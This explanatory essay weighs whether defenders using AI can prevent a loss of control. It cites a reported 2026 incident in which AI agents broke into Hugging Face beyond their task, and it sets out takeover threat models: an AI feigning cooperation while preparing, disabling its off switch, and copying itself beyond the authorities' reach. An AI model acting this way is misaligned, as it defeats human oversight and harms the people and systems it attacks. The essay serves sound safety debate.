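# Can defenders with the same AI prevent a loss of control? The offence-defence argument against AI doomsday scenarios

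## The dispute and the terms it uses

According to the offence-defence argument against AI doomsday scenarios, defenders can use the same AI as attackers to find and fix weak points in computer systems, so AI will not escape human control or, if it does, will not do catastrophic damage. The argument's terms come from computer security and, before that, the study of war. Critics reply that a capable enough AI system could gain a lead, or an inside position, that no defender could match.

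Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, and within a decade another mathematician, Norbert Wiener, warned that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and that people would be unable to stop them, as Veiga recounts in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). In the summer of 2026, AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' computers during tests. By September, the heads of the largest AI companies and the US president were publicly disagreeing about how much the break-ins mattered.

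### September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking AI companies to slow down. He gave two reasons, that AI had begun to speed up the research that produces more capable AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the startup Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that was just as misaligned (pursuing aims its developers did not intend) might be able to seize the whole internet with a "persistent botnet". A botnet is a network of hijacked machines controlled remotely. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expected the scale to keep growing if AI became more powerful without guardrails.

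This forecast is conditional and fairly loose. Amodei described what a swarm could do and gave no probability that one would do it. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, noted that Amodei gave few specifics about how the takeover would unfold. The window he named runs from March to September 2027, so the forecast is still untested as of early December 2026.

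His remedy has three steps:

1. Each company that builds frontier models (the most capable models in existence at a given time) gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of that coordination is legally difficult without government support.
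3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. He was not proposing to halt training.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised evaluators similar access, and Elon Musk also endorsed the essay (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Others saw the essay as self-interested. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya read it as a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic.

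President Trump answered on 14 September with six social media posts. He called himself the "Hoax Buster" and said the hoax was the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world, with robots marching into cities, as quoted in RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026). He wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. A day earlier, as Veiga reported, he had acknowledged a need for some regulation.

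Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips behind advanced AI, gave the best-known number in the dispute when he told CBS there was a "0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world. He called the warnings irresponsible, but Hong (2026), in *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*, also reported that he considered concerns about AI safety legitimate and wanted companies to put engineering resources into safety and verification. His number refers only to the world ending by 2030, though people often compare it with Amodei's forecast as if it were an estimate of the chance of a botnet.

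A week later Nvidia released software for confining and monitoring AI agents, and one of its vice presidents said the software could have stopped the Hugging Face break-in if AI companies had been using it in their tests. Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*, pointed out that fast AI development sells Nvidia's chips, and that more spending on security against rogue agents would too. Both camps have money at stake, so their motives are little help in judging who is right.

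Security specialists were split. In *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, an Associated Press report of 23 September, Ortutay (2026) summarised the defenders' case in her own words, writing that cybersecurity has always been a cat-and-mouse game in which defences get stronger just as hackers do. The sceptics she named objected on other grounds. Vishal Misra of Columbia University blamed lax security in the sandboxes (the isolated environments where companies test AI), Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne blamed negligence, and John Thickstun of Cornell University pointed to the massive data centres that the best models need. Ortutay also qualified the cat-and-mouse comparison, noting that a company like Google could strengthen its defences, but schools, hospitals and water treatment systems can take years to patch their software.

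The people Sabin interviewed also gave differing views. Numa Dhamani of iVerify thought taking over the whole internet was nearly impossible, because it runs on so many disparate networks and technologies. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel thought persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage, since they would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers. These views are compatible, because an attacker can do enormous damage without taking over anything like the entire internet. Dhamani said the more useful question was what "take over" means in practice.

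The quarrel ended for the moment with a one-page White House accord acceptable to both sides. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed to it on 29 September. It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators. Trump described it as "morally binding", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, while Amodei called it only "a start". In November Amodei followed up with an outline for legislation. He also wrote, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), that the same AI systems, if directed well, are likely to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious AI. So the most prominent person to warn of the danger accepts the defenders' premise that AI helps defence. The two sides still disagree about whether it helps enough, and soon enough.

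### Agents, flaws and fixes

An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. It can act on its own output, whereas a chatbot's bad answer has no further effect unless somebody acts on it. A swarm is many agents working together.

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that lets someone do what its owner does not permit, such as a bug in a website that shows one customer another customer's records. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. Many vulnerabilities never have an exploit because they are too hard to reach or too minor to be worth the effort. A patch is a change to software that removes a vulnerability, and it protects a machine only once someone installs it there. Finding a vulnerability, turning it into an exploit, writing a patch and installing it are separate tasks, and AI may be much better at some than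 at others.

Some break-ins do not depend on faulty code. Ortutay reported that OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's servers partly with stolen credentials. Patching a program does not stop someone from using a stolen password, but weak rules about who may hold which credentials are still a flaw in the system.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run or alter it. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for abuse and cut users off, but nobody can do this with a copy of an open-weight model on a stranger's machine. According to Sabin, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence has seen malicious users switch to open models after running into Claude's safeguards.

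### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is harm done by people who direct an AI system. A criminal who has an agent break into a bank is misusing the agent, however independently it works. Loss of control involves harm that a system does against its operators' wishes, and writers disagree about how severe the harm must be for the term to apply.

The most widely used definition of loss of control comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to shape. Under this definition, one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition's wording, as quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), was "no clear path to regaining control". The newer definition explicitly covers cases in which people regain control but suffer terrible losses in doing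 so.

Other definitions are much broader. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies the term whenever developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. *Signals in the Noise* treats loss of control as a matter of degree and notes that a chatbot that gets around one of its guardrails is technically an instance. Loss of control in that sense happens every day, and the Hugging Face break-in clearly qualifies. The break-in does not meet the International Report's definition, because it ended and did minimal economic damage. That stricter definition is the useful one for judging the defenders' argument, which is about whether people could stop a misbehaving system and recover.

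*Assessing the Empirical Evidence* also adopts a distinction from the International Report's 2025 edition. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that get around or oppose human oversight. In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI systems because competitors are doing so or because they have come to trust the systems' judgement. The offence-defence argument offers little reassurance about passive loss of control, because there is no attacker to defend against.

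The line between misuse and loss of control can blur. Someone might deliberately release an agent and then be unable to recall it. Negligence is also hard to classify. If Guerrero-Saade is right, people at OpenAI were careless, but nobody there directed the agents to attack Hugging Face, so "misuse" does not fit. A loss of control can result from human carelessness as well as from an AI's scheming.

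### The offence-defence balance

The idea of a balance between offence and defence comes from international relations. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis wrote that offence has the advantage when destroying the other side's army and taking its territory is easier than defending one's own. He divided this into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar an opponent spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether a state, with the forces it already has, does better to strike first or to wait. Jervis tied the answers mainly to technology and geography, and stressed that leaders can misjudge them. In 1914 European governments expected the attacker to win quickly, but trenches and machine guns held the lines in place for years.

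Rebecca Slayton applied the idea to computer networks in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017). She thought it was misguided to make the sweeping claim, as many scholars and officials had, that cyberspace favours offence. She defined the balance as the value of an attack minus its cost, compared with the value of the defence minus its cost, for particular adversaries with particular skills. Her test case was Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. She estimated that it very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost the defenders, even though the attack worked. She attributed the success of offence mostly to poor management by defenders and to the simpler goals that attackers tend to have.

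For most purposes, the offence-defence balance can be defined more simply as the cost of a successful attack compared with the cost of preventing it. Slayton's warning that there is no single balance for "the internet" still applies, and AI could favour defence at Google but offence at a rural hospital. Her value term is also hard to apply to a misaligned AI system. A state weighs whether an attack is worth the money, but Amodei described the agents in the Hugging Face incident as attacking targets unrelated to their task and sacrificing themselves for the success of the group. High costs might not deter such agents, particularly if somebody else was paying for the computers.

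An attacker needs only one usable flaw, so a defender has to close them all. But the defender owns the system, can read its code, and may have better tools. People often cite one of these points as if it refuted the other.

Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and the defender has a 99% chance of fixing each one before an attacker arrives. If the flaws are independent, the defender has about a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of fixing them all, so at least one flaw remains about 63% of the time. At 99.9% per flaw, the chance of fixing them all rises to about 90%.

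The attacker still has to find the flaws that remain. Suppose he works from outside, without the code, and has a 10% chance of spotting each one. If the defender again has a 99% chance of catching each flaw, the chance that any given flaw lets the attacker in is 1% × 10% = 0.1%. Across 100 flaws, his chance of finding at least one way in is 1 − 0.999^100, or just under 10%. If he could spot every remaining flaw, it would be 63%. The need to close every flaw therefore appears in the calculation as an exponent, while the defender's home advantage changes the probabilities. Better AI could raise either side's chance of finding flaws. Real flaws are also not independent (one programmer's bad habit can produce dozens), so the calculation illustrates the structure of the problem and is not a prediction.

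The home advantage is also uneven. A hospital owns its machines but usually not the code that runs on them, so it has to wait for the supplier to fix any flaws. With open-source software, the attacker can read the same code as the defender.

### Three things people call doomsday

"Doomsday" covers at least three different claims in this dispute: that AI will cause very damaging disruption, that people will lose control of AI permanently or for a long time, and that AI will kill everyone.

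Costly disruption can happen without a rogue AI or an attacker. In 2024 a faulty update from a cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, and people then repaired the damage. Amodei is forecasting disruption when he gives a figure of hundreds of billions of dollars, though the word "persistent" in his forecast suggests something worse.

A loss of control is lasting if people cannot recover from it. A botnet that defenders cleared away in a month would be a disaster but not a lasting loss of control; it would be both if they could never remove it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. It also reports a 2025 proposal to grade cases by severity and persistence, which fits the botnet example. On likelihood, the International Report found early signs of some of the relevant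 capabilities, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. It called the risk "unusually ambiguous", as Veiga quotes it. That assessment dates from February 2026, before the summer's break-ins.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that even an irreversible loss of control need not lead to extinction or catastrophe, and might instead leave humanity marginalised indefinitely. Extinction could also happen without any loss of control, if people used an obedient AI system to make and spread a deadly enough disease. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that September, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at 10%. Huang's 0% covers only the years to 2030. Both numbers could be right if all of the risk fell after 2030, though it seems unlikely that either man meant that.

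Evidence about one of these claims therefore does not settle the others. If defenders patch the world's browsers faster than attackers can exploit them, that is good evidence against the botnet but weak evidence about engineered diseases. If a swarm causes hundreds of billions of dollars of damage in 2027 and engineers then clean it up, Amodei will have been right about the damage, but Huang's statement about the end of the world will not have been disproved.

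## The two arguments and what each must assume

### Good AI against bad AI

Yann LeCun put the defenders' argument bluntly in a public debate in 2019, when he was Facebook's chief AI scientist. He wrote that a machine built solely to neutralise an evil superintelligent one (an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) "will win every time, if given similar amounts of computing resources". His reason, according to a transcript, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019), was that specialised machines always beat general ones. In an earlier, half-joking version, which Luke Muehlhauser reproduced on his website, the defending AI puts all its power into one goal, while the hostile AI has to use some of its power to take over the world.

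Specialisation probably would not settle the contest, because a hostile AI could also run specialised attack tools, and the defending machine would have to protect everything its opponent might attack. LeCun's argument therefore depends mostly on his condition about computing resources. He also never meant the defending machine to be the main protection. It came last in his list of answers, and he thought engineers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a powerful machine open-ended goals without safeguards.

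By 2024 LeCun was asking for defenders to have more than equal resources. In an interview with TIME, he described the future as "my good AI against your bad AI" and said that "smarter, good AIs" would take down badly behaved ones, as police and armies do. He wanted companies to publish their models so that progress would be fast and bad actors would always trail. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open-source AI. LeCun answered that many Americans have access to very powerful weapons even though the police have a legal monopoly. But police mostly respond to shootings after they happen, which makes them a poor model for stopping an attack from which people could not recover.

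The break-ins of summer 2026 did not change LeCun's mind. He blamed them on leaky sandboxes (Constantin, 2026, *'I think he's completely deluded'*) and had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). In Seoul that October he said that AI improves gradually and in many fields, so no AI with superhuman powers could suddenly appear and rule humanity (Park, 2026, *Yann LeCun: "AI domination of humanity is science fiction"*, in Korean). He had also told a United Nations audience that AI can improve itself in coding and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, but hardly anywhere else (transcript in Belshaw, 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*). If LeCun is right, defenders have good reason to expect to keep up. But coding is an awkward exception, because hacking is largely coding, and so is much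 of AI research.

### Making the world harder to attack

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, takes the danger much more seriously than LeCun does. In a 2023 essay he proposed "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, the idea of speeding up technologies that make protection easier than attack. He has contrasted islands, where the sea kept people safe enough to be open and democratic, with the Mongolian steppe, where people had to conquer or be conquered.

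He applied the idea to AI takeover in *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its pessimistic ending, an AI system called Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Buterin expected slower progress but set that disagreement aside. He objected that the leading AI in the scenario gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay "in roughly the same place". He reasoned that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors and air filters.

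Buterin thought that the "endgame" for software strongly favours defence. If only attackers had a superintelligent bug-finder, they would find a lot of bugs. Once developers have one too, they can run it on their code before release, and attackers with the same tool will find little that is new. Buterin expected some flaws to survive, because human intentions are hard to specify and companies will not bother to perfect unimportant software, but he did not expect them to survive in systems on which people's lives depend. He cited a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, but the trend came from an AI-generated survey and assumed top-quality security techniques, so it is weak evidence about ordinary software.

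He argues that defenders do not have to win outright. An AI system that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance of partial failure could deter it from attacking. This is a useful point, but it assumes that the AI weighs its losses and would be content to wait.

Buterin stated three conditions that his argument needs. Local authorities, rather than puppets of one AI, must run physical security. The hostile AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody tries to resist. He wrote that defence is unrealistic "in those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead". He therefore wants to slow the development of superintelligent AI, preferably by a treaty on advanced hardware, and to spread AI widely enough that nobody falls hopelessly behind. He prefers defences that protect potential victims ("armor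 the sheep") to those that find and stop attackers ("hunt down all the wolves"), because a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and use it to attack.

### Keeping capable AI from becoming powerful

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, start from a different view of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's environment. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing, but they think people can use audits, monitoring, fail-safes and strict limits on each system's access to stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power.

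Narayanan and Kapoor place most of the protection outside the AI model. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into giving up a password. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, so training it to refuse will not work well. Email filters and secure browsers work whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor think these defences would also protect against misaligned AI. They add that giving defenders powerful AI "often improves the offense-defense balance in their favor", because defenders can probe their own systems and fix what they find.

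Their general policy is resilience, the capacity to deal with harm, which includes both making trouble less likely and limiting the damage when something goes wrong. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because a flaw in one widely used model would expose everything built on it. They cite as a precedent the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They admit that some of their recommendations, such as publishing models openly, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control if one ever appeared.

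Narayanan and Kapoor predict that organisations will take decades to adopt AI fully, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and this should limit how much power AI systems acquire. But slow adoption also works against their argument about defence. A hospital that is slow to adopt AI for its patients may also be slow to adopt it for its defences, while criminals and misaligned agents do not need institutional approval. Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to give defenders incentives to adopt AI, which would help. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, a large omission for anyone using it as a general answer to doomsday scenarios. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes their claims about slow adoption and their claim that people can control AI without first aligning it.

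LeCun, Buterin, and Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore lose confidence in their arguments for different reasons. LeCun expects good AI to defeat bad AI, so his argument assumes that the good AI is at least as strong. Buterin accepts superintelligence for the sake of argument and would worry most about a large gap between the strongest AI and the next strongest. Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent. An AI that clearly outperformed people working with AI tools would damage their argument, even if several companies had one.

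### Six assumptions behind the defence

The journalist Carl Franzen gave a popular version of the argument in September 2026. If a powerful AI ever threatened us, he wrote, humanity could fight back with "other comparably powerful, human-aligned AIs" (Franzen, 2026, in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). "Comparably powerful" and "human-aligned" are both substantial assumptions. To conclude that defenders with the same AI will prevent a lasting loss of control, one needs roughly six:

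1. Defenders find the vulnerabilities that attackers would find. They can afford to miss a flaw that no attacker could reach or recognise. This covers weak passwords and badly chosen permissions as well as faulty code.
2. They repair those vulnerabilities in time. The campaign group PauseAI points out in *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety* that users can take months to install a patch. The exposure window is the time between the moment a vulnerability can be exploited and the moment the patch is installed.
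3. They have AI about as capable as the attacker's when they need it. This condition is called parity. A strong model in a company's laboratory does not give parity to a town council that cannot use it, and *The dual-use gap* accordingly asks who actually receives the defensive benefits of AI.
4. Self-improving AI does not destroy parity. AI is self-improving, in the sense that matters here, when it does a growing share of the research that produces more capable AI. Buterin told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that if every AI's power grows exponentially, the ratios between them stay the same, but faster-than-exponential growth makes a small lead grow.
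5. The defenders' AI is loyal. It reports the flaws it finds, writes sound patches and does not help the attacker. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception by AI "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Most of the people on the other side think it is much harder than that.
6. Defenders can contain a break-in, and no other route to control is open. Even perfect software would not stop an AI that gained control through an engineered disease or by persuading officials to hand over power. Buterin has argued that one field in which attack is easier need not be fatal, since strong defences elsewhere can compensate. That may be true of armies and castles, but it is hard to see how good software security would compensate for a spreading virus.

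The list fits the claim about lasting loss of control. The claim that AI will not cause even a few hundred billion dollars of damage requires stronger versions of most of these assumptions, because a short exposure window or a brief loss of parity could allow that much damage.

### The argument that AI could win

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known version of the opposing argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Its central idea is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. Whether anyone gains one depends largely on how quickly AI improves. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks, the first project to start would probably finish before its rivals began, even if they were only months behind. If the same change took decades, several projects would probably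 go through it together, and none would get far enough ahead.

Bostrom also described how a takeover might proceed. The AI improves itself, then prepares in secret while appearing cooperative, and acts openly only once resistance is unlikely to succeed. Until then, defenders in this scenario have little to respond to.

Bostrom argued that an AI with almost any goal has reasons to acquire resources and to avoid being switched off. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the same point in the 2019 debate with a toy mathematical model. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a human might switch it off, and the robot has a button that disables the human. The robot's best strategy includes pressing the button, although nobody gave it any desire for power or survival. LeCun replied that people would add safeguards to the goal, just as they put brakes on cars. Russell answered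 that Facebook had itself used the wrong objective, maximising clicks, in a system that reached billions of people. Russell is right about his model, but we cannot infer from it how often real training produces such behaviour. The neuroscientist Tony Zador pointed out in the same debate that the calculation changes if the robot expects retaliation, which is much like Buterin's point about deterrence.

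Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in a 2022 post, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, that AI could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. He estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. The copies could earn money, recruit human allies and set up computers out of reach of the authorities. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) similarly describes millions of copies working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world may slow them down. A million copies at ten times human speed would do about as much thinking in a day as ten million people.

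Karnofsky also considered the objection that many companies and governments would have AI, so no one could dominate. He thought this was a reasonable reply to many stories about military technology, but not to one in which AIs have different goals from humans and are willing to cooperate with one another. Spreading AI more widely might then just increase the number of AIs opposed to humans. Parity between projects would therefore address Bostrom's concern about one project's lead, but not Karnofsky's concern.

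In the pessimistic ending of *AI 2027*, the AI also needs no dramatic escape, because the leading company wrongly believes it has solved alignment, and political and business leaders come to trust its systems. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, conceded to Buterin that a rival, aligned superintelligence could foil any particular plan, such as one based on bioweapons. But he feared that even a six-month lead would be too big for the defenders to overcome, he wrote in the discussion under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025). He would have been more optimistic if several companies were within three months of the frontier, but even then he expected the extra work of making AI safe to set a careful company back by more than three months.

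Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might take off, replied that six months seemed fine, because it would take years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover. If he is right, a lead is dangerous only when its holder can use it to take control before the others catch up. A six-month lead would be decisive if defenders could lose everything in a week of hacking, but much less so if the leading AI first had to build factories.

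Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the starkest version of the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that companies cannot choose what AI systems will end up pursuing, because they grow the systems through training rather than design them. They do not claim to know how a superintelligent AI would defeat humanity. A beginner who plays a strong chess program cannot predict its moves either, but can predict that it will win. They also argue that humanity would get no second attempt after losing. The argument requires few details about how the AI would win, but it must assume an enormous gap in ability. A chess master who gives up enough pieces at the start can lose to a weaker player, and humanity would start with almost all the resources. Kokotajlo replies that an AI trusted by its developer and the government would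 have "the better hand of cards" as well as being the better player.

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (Bengio, 2024), Yoshua Bengio replies to the idea that good AIs would win because there are more good people. He argues that a well-meaning owner's AI may still behave badly. He adds that good AIs could lose even if they were the majority, because a rogue AI could strike first and choose the form of attack that is hardest to defend against.

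The opposing argument also rests on assumptions, and it needs at least four:

1. An AI system has harmful aims. They might come from a flaw in training or from a person who deliberately supplies them. Bengio mentions people who would welcome AI overlords.
2. The system has enough capability, or enough copies, to overcome the people and other AI systems that resist it.
3. It gets an opening, such as an unpatched vulnerability, a careless operator or a government's trust.
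4. It persists after people discover it. It might have copies in many places, or control of something that people cannot afford to switch off. An attack that disabled all resistance at once would meet this condition immediately.

All four conditions must be true of the same system, or of systems that work together. A misaligned model on a student's laptop meets the first condition but poses little threat to civilisation. Kokotajlo similarly wrote that misalignment might be acceptable in weaker AIs, but not in the most powerful ones.

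### Who needs more to go right?

Pessimists object that safety requires defenders to succeed everywhere and every time, while optimists object that a takeover requires a long series of unlikely events. LeCun told TIME that the question about AI was "whether there is a way that it will go right", not whether it could go bad. One safe way to build AI is enough if everybody uses it, but its existence does not stop a hurried company from building AI another way.

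Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of *AI 2027* in which the defenders win. He predicted that Buterin would struggle to explain who builds the defensive tools, and when, given that a hostile AI might already be undermining the builders. Buterin had put *AI 2027* through a similar test. Neither exercise can settle the question, since any detailed story about the future is improbable. Showing that Consensus-1's bioweapons might fail is a good objection to that ending, but a weaker one to the general claim, because an AI could use some other method. Abram Demski, another participant in the discussion, wrote that a superintelligence's chosen method would probably be better than any plan we could think of. This is plausible, but it can also become an excuse for never specifying a method. Years of failing to find a workable route to a takeover would be some evidence that a takeover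 is hard.

Requiring every assumption in an argument to hold is fair when each one is necessary and nothing can substitute for it. The pessimists' four assumptions mostly meet this condition because they are so broad. For example, an AI without any opening cannot take over, whatever its aims. The defenders' six meet it less consistently, since containment can make up for a missed vulnerability, and fast repair can make up for finding a flaw late. The AI's loyalty is harder to replace. If defenders use one misaligned model to find flaws, write patches and watch for intruders, they may have no other way to detect if it acts against them.

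Even when every link is necessary, one must multiply the chance of the first link by the chance of the second given that the first holds, and so on, rather than multiply their separate probabilities. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump, who went on to win the Republican nomination, about a 2% chance of winning it. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each. But a candidate who survives the first few stages has shown that he is stronger than people thought, so his chances at the later ones should go up.

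The same mistake is easy to make about AI. Suppose each of the pessimists' four assumptions has a 50% chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.5^4, or about 6%. Now suppose that they all depend on one unknown fact, which is whether AI will become vastly more capable than people. Say there is a 50% chance that it will, in which case each assumption has a 90% chance of being true, and otherwise each has a 10% chance. Each assumption still has a 50% chance overall. But the chance of all four is now

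0.5 × 0.9^4 + 0.5 × 0.1^4 ≈ 33%.

That is more than five times the first answer, though nobody has become more pessimistic about any single assumption.

Correlation can help the defenders' chain in the same way. If six assumptions are independent and each has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all six hold is about 53%. If we don't know how they are correlated, that chance could be anywhere from 40%, when no two ever fail together, to 90%, when they always fail together. A critic who multiplies the six probabilities and concludes that the defenders will probably lose about half the time has assumed independence without arguing for it.

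Backup safeguards are different, because defenders need only one of them to work. If three safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, all three fail together once in 1,000 cases. But if there is a 5% chance of a fault that disables all three, such as a hidden flaw in the AI model that runs them, the chance that they all fail rises to about 5%. That is 50 times higher, even if each safeguard still fails only 10% of the time overall. Engineers call a failure with such a shared source a common-cause failure. Demski gave a reason to expect one among AI systems: even hundreds of competing companies would train their models with similar methods on similar data.

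Parity and loyalty are the factors most likely to affect several assumptions in this dispute at once. An attacker with much better AI would find more flaws, exploit them sooner and be harder to evict, so the defenders' first two assumptions and their hope of containment could fail together. Defenders with loyal AI as good as the attacker's would be better at finding flaws, fixing them in time and evicting the attacker. So it makes little sense to estimate the chance of success at each task before asking how capable and loyal the defenders' AI will be.

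The comparison also depends on the length of time considered. A constant 2% yearly risk of a lasting loss of control, independent from year to year, would add up to about 45% over 30 years. Buterin would reply that the risk should fall as people harden their systems, while someone who expects self-improving AI would say that it could rise. Either could be right, and one year without a loss of control would not be enough to show which.

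Narayanan and Kapoor would object to putting numbers on any of this. They argue that AI catastrophe has no useful reference class of past events and no precise model, so estimates of its probability are personal judgements that vary wildly. They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning the true risk might be zero. This uncertainty is a good reason not to trust a precise figure, and also a reason to expect the pessimists' assumptions to be correlated, since one discovery about how AI systems behave could make several of them much more or much less likely at once. Bengio agrees that nobody has a proper quantitative model, but he thinks expert judgement still has some value. He cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause harm on the level of extinction.

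The two sides may also disagree about how much safety is enough. Bengio suggested in the 2019 debate that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the alignment problem, while Russell would not be. If failure meant human extinction, the remaining 0.1% would be an expected loss of about eight million lives, not counting future generations.

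## Finding software flaws with the same AI

The defenders' first assumption is that they will find the flaws an attacker would find. Until 2026, AI was not much help with this. Josh Aas wrote in the Internet Security Research Group's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026) that most AI-written vulnerability reports an open-source project received in 2025 were probably "slop". By mid-2026, such reports usually pointed to a real bug, though they often got the severity wrong. Aas doubted that human researchers could now do better than AI at reducing the flaws in a body of code. He said he did not know whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

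### How a model searches code

Before language models, defenders had two main ways to look for unknown flaws. One was fuzzing, in which a tool feeds software huge numbers of odd inputs and checks for crashes. Fuzzing takes little effort, but it reaches some parts of the code much better than others. The other was to have an expert read the code and reason about what could go wrong. Experts find subtler flaws, but they are slow and scarce. A language model can do this kind of reading on thousands of files at once.

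Reading alone produces too many false alarms. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, tried older models such as GPT-4 on risky parts of its code and found too many errors in their reports to use them widely. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), the models then improved a great deal, and Mozilla also began running them inside a harness, which is software that lets a model test its guesses. The process goes roughly like this:

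1. The harness gives the model one file, tells it that there is a bug in that part of the code, and asks it to find the bug.
2. The model guesses what could go wrong and writes a test case, a small input that should trigger the fault.
3. The harness runs the test. If the fault does not appear, the guess goes no further.
4. Mozilla removes duplicates, and its engineers judge how serious each remaining bug is and fix it.

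Mozilla ran many of these searches in parallel, each on its own temporary virtual machine.

The same search helps both attackers and defenders because it produces a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it. An engineer needs both to write a patch, and an attacker could use them to start on an exploit. The attacker usually has more work left to do. Firefox, for example, confines each website to a sandbox, so attackers usually have to combine several serious bugs to take over the browser. Mozilla fixes any serious bug on the assumption that it might be exploitable, normally without checking whether it is.

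OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes a system that automates even more of the work. It finds flaws in Linux, assesses whether an attacker could exploit them, and writes patches. In one run it confirmed 948 flaws of a type that lets someone with limited access to a machine gain full control of it. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. Many software companies and some criminal groups could afford that, and an attacker could build the same system without the patching step.

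### More searching on both sides

If AI makes everyone better at finding flaws, it is not obvious who benefits. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) gave the standard answer that attackers may gain at first and defenders later.

They began by arguing that the usual definitions overlook how the balance between attacker and defender may change as both sides spend more. If an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, people often describe the balance as 3 to 1, which implies that $6 million would beat $2 million. But doubling the spending on a defence can more than double its value. A wall along a whole border costs twice as much as a wall along half of it and is far more than twice as good, because an attacker can go around the half wall.

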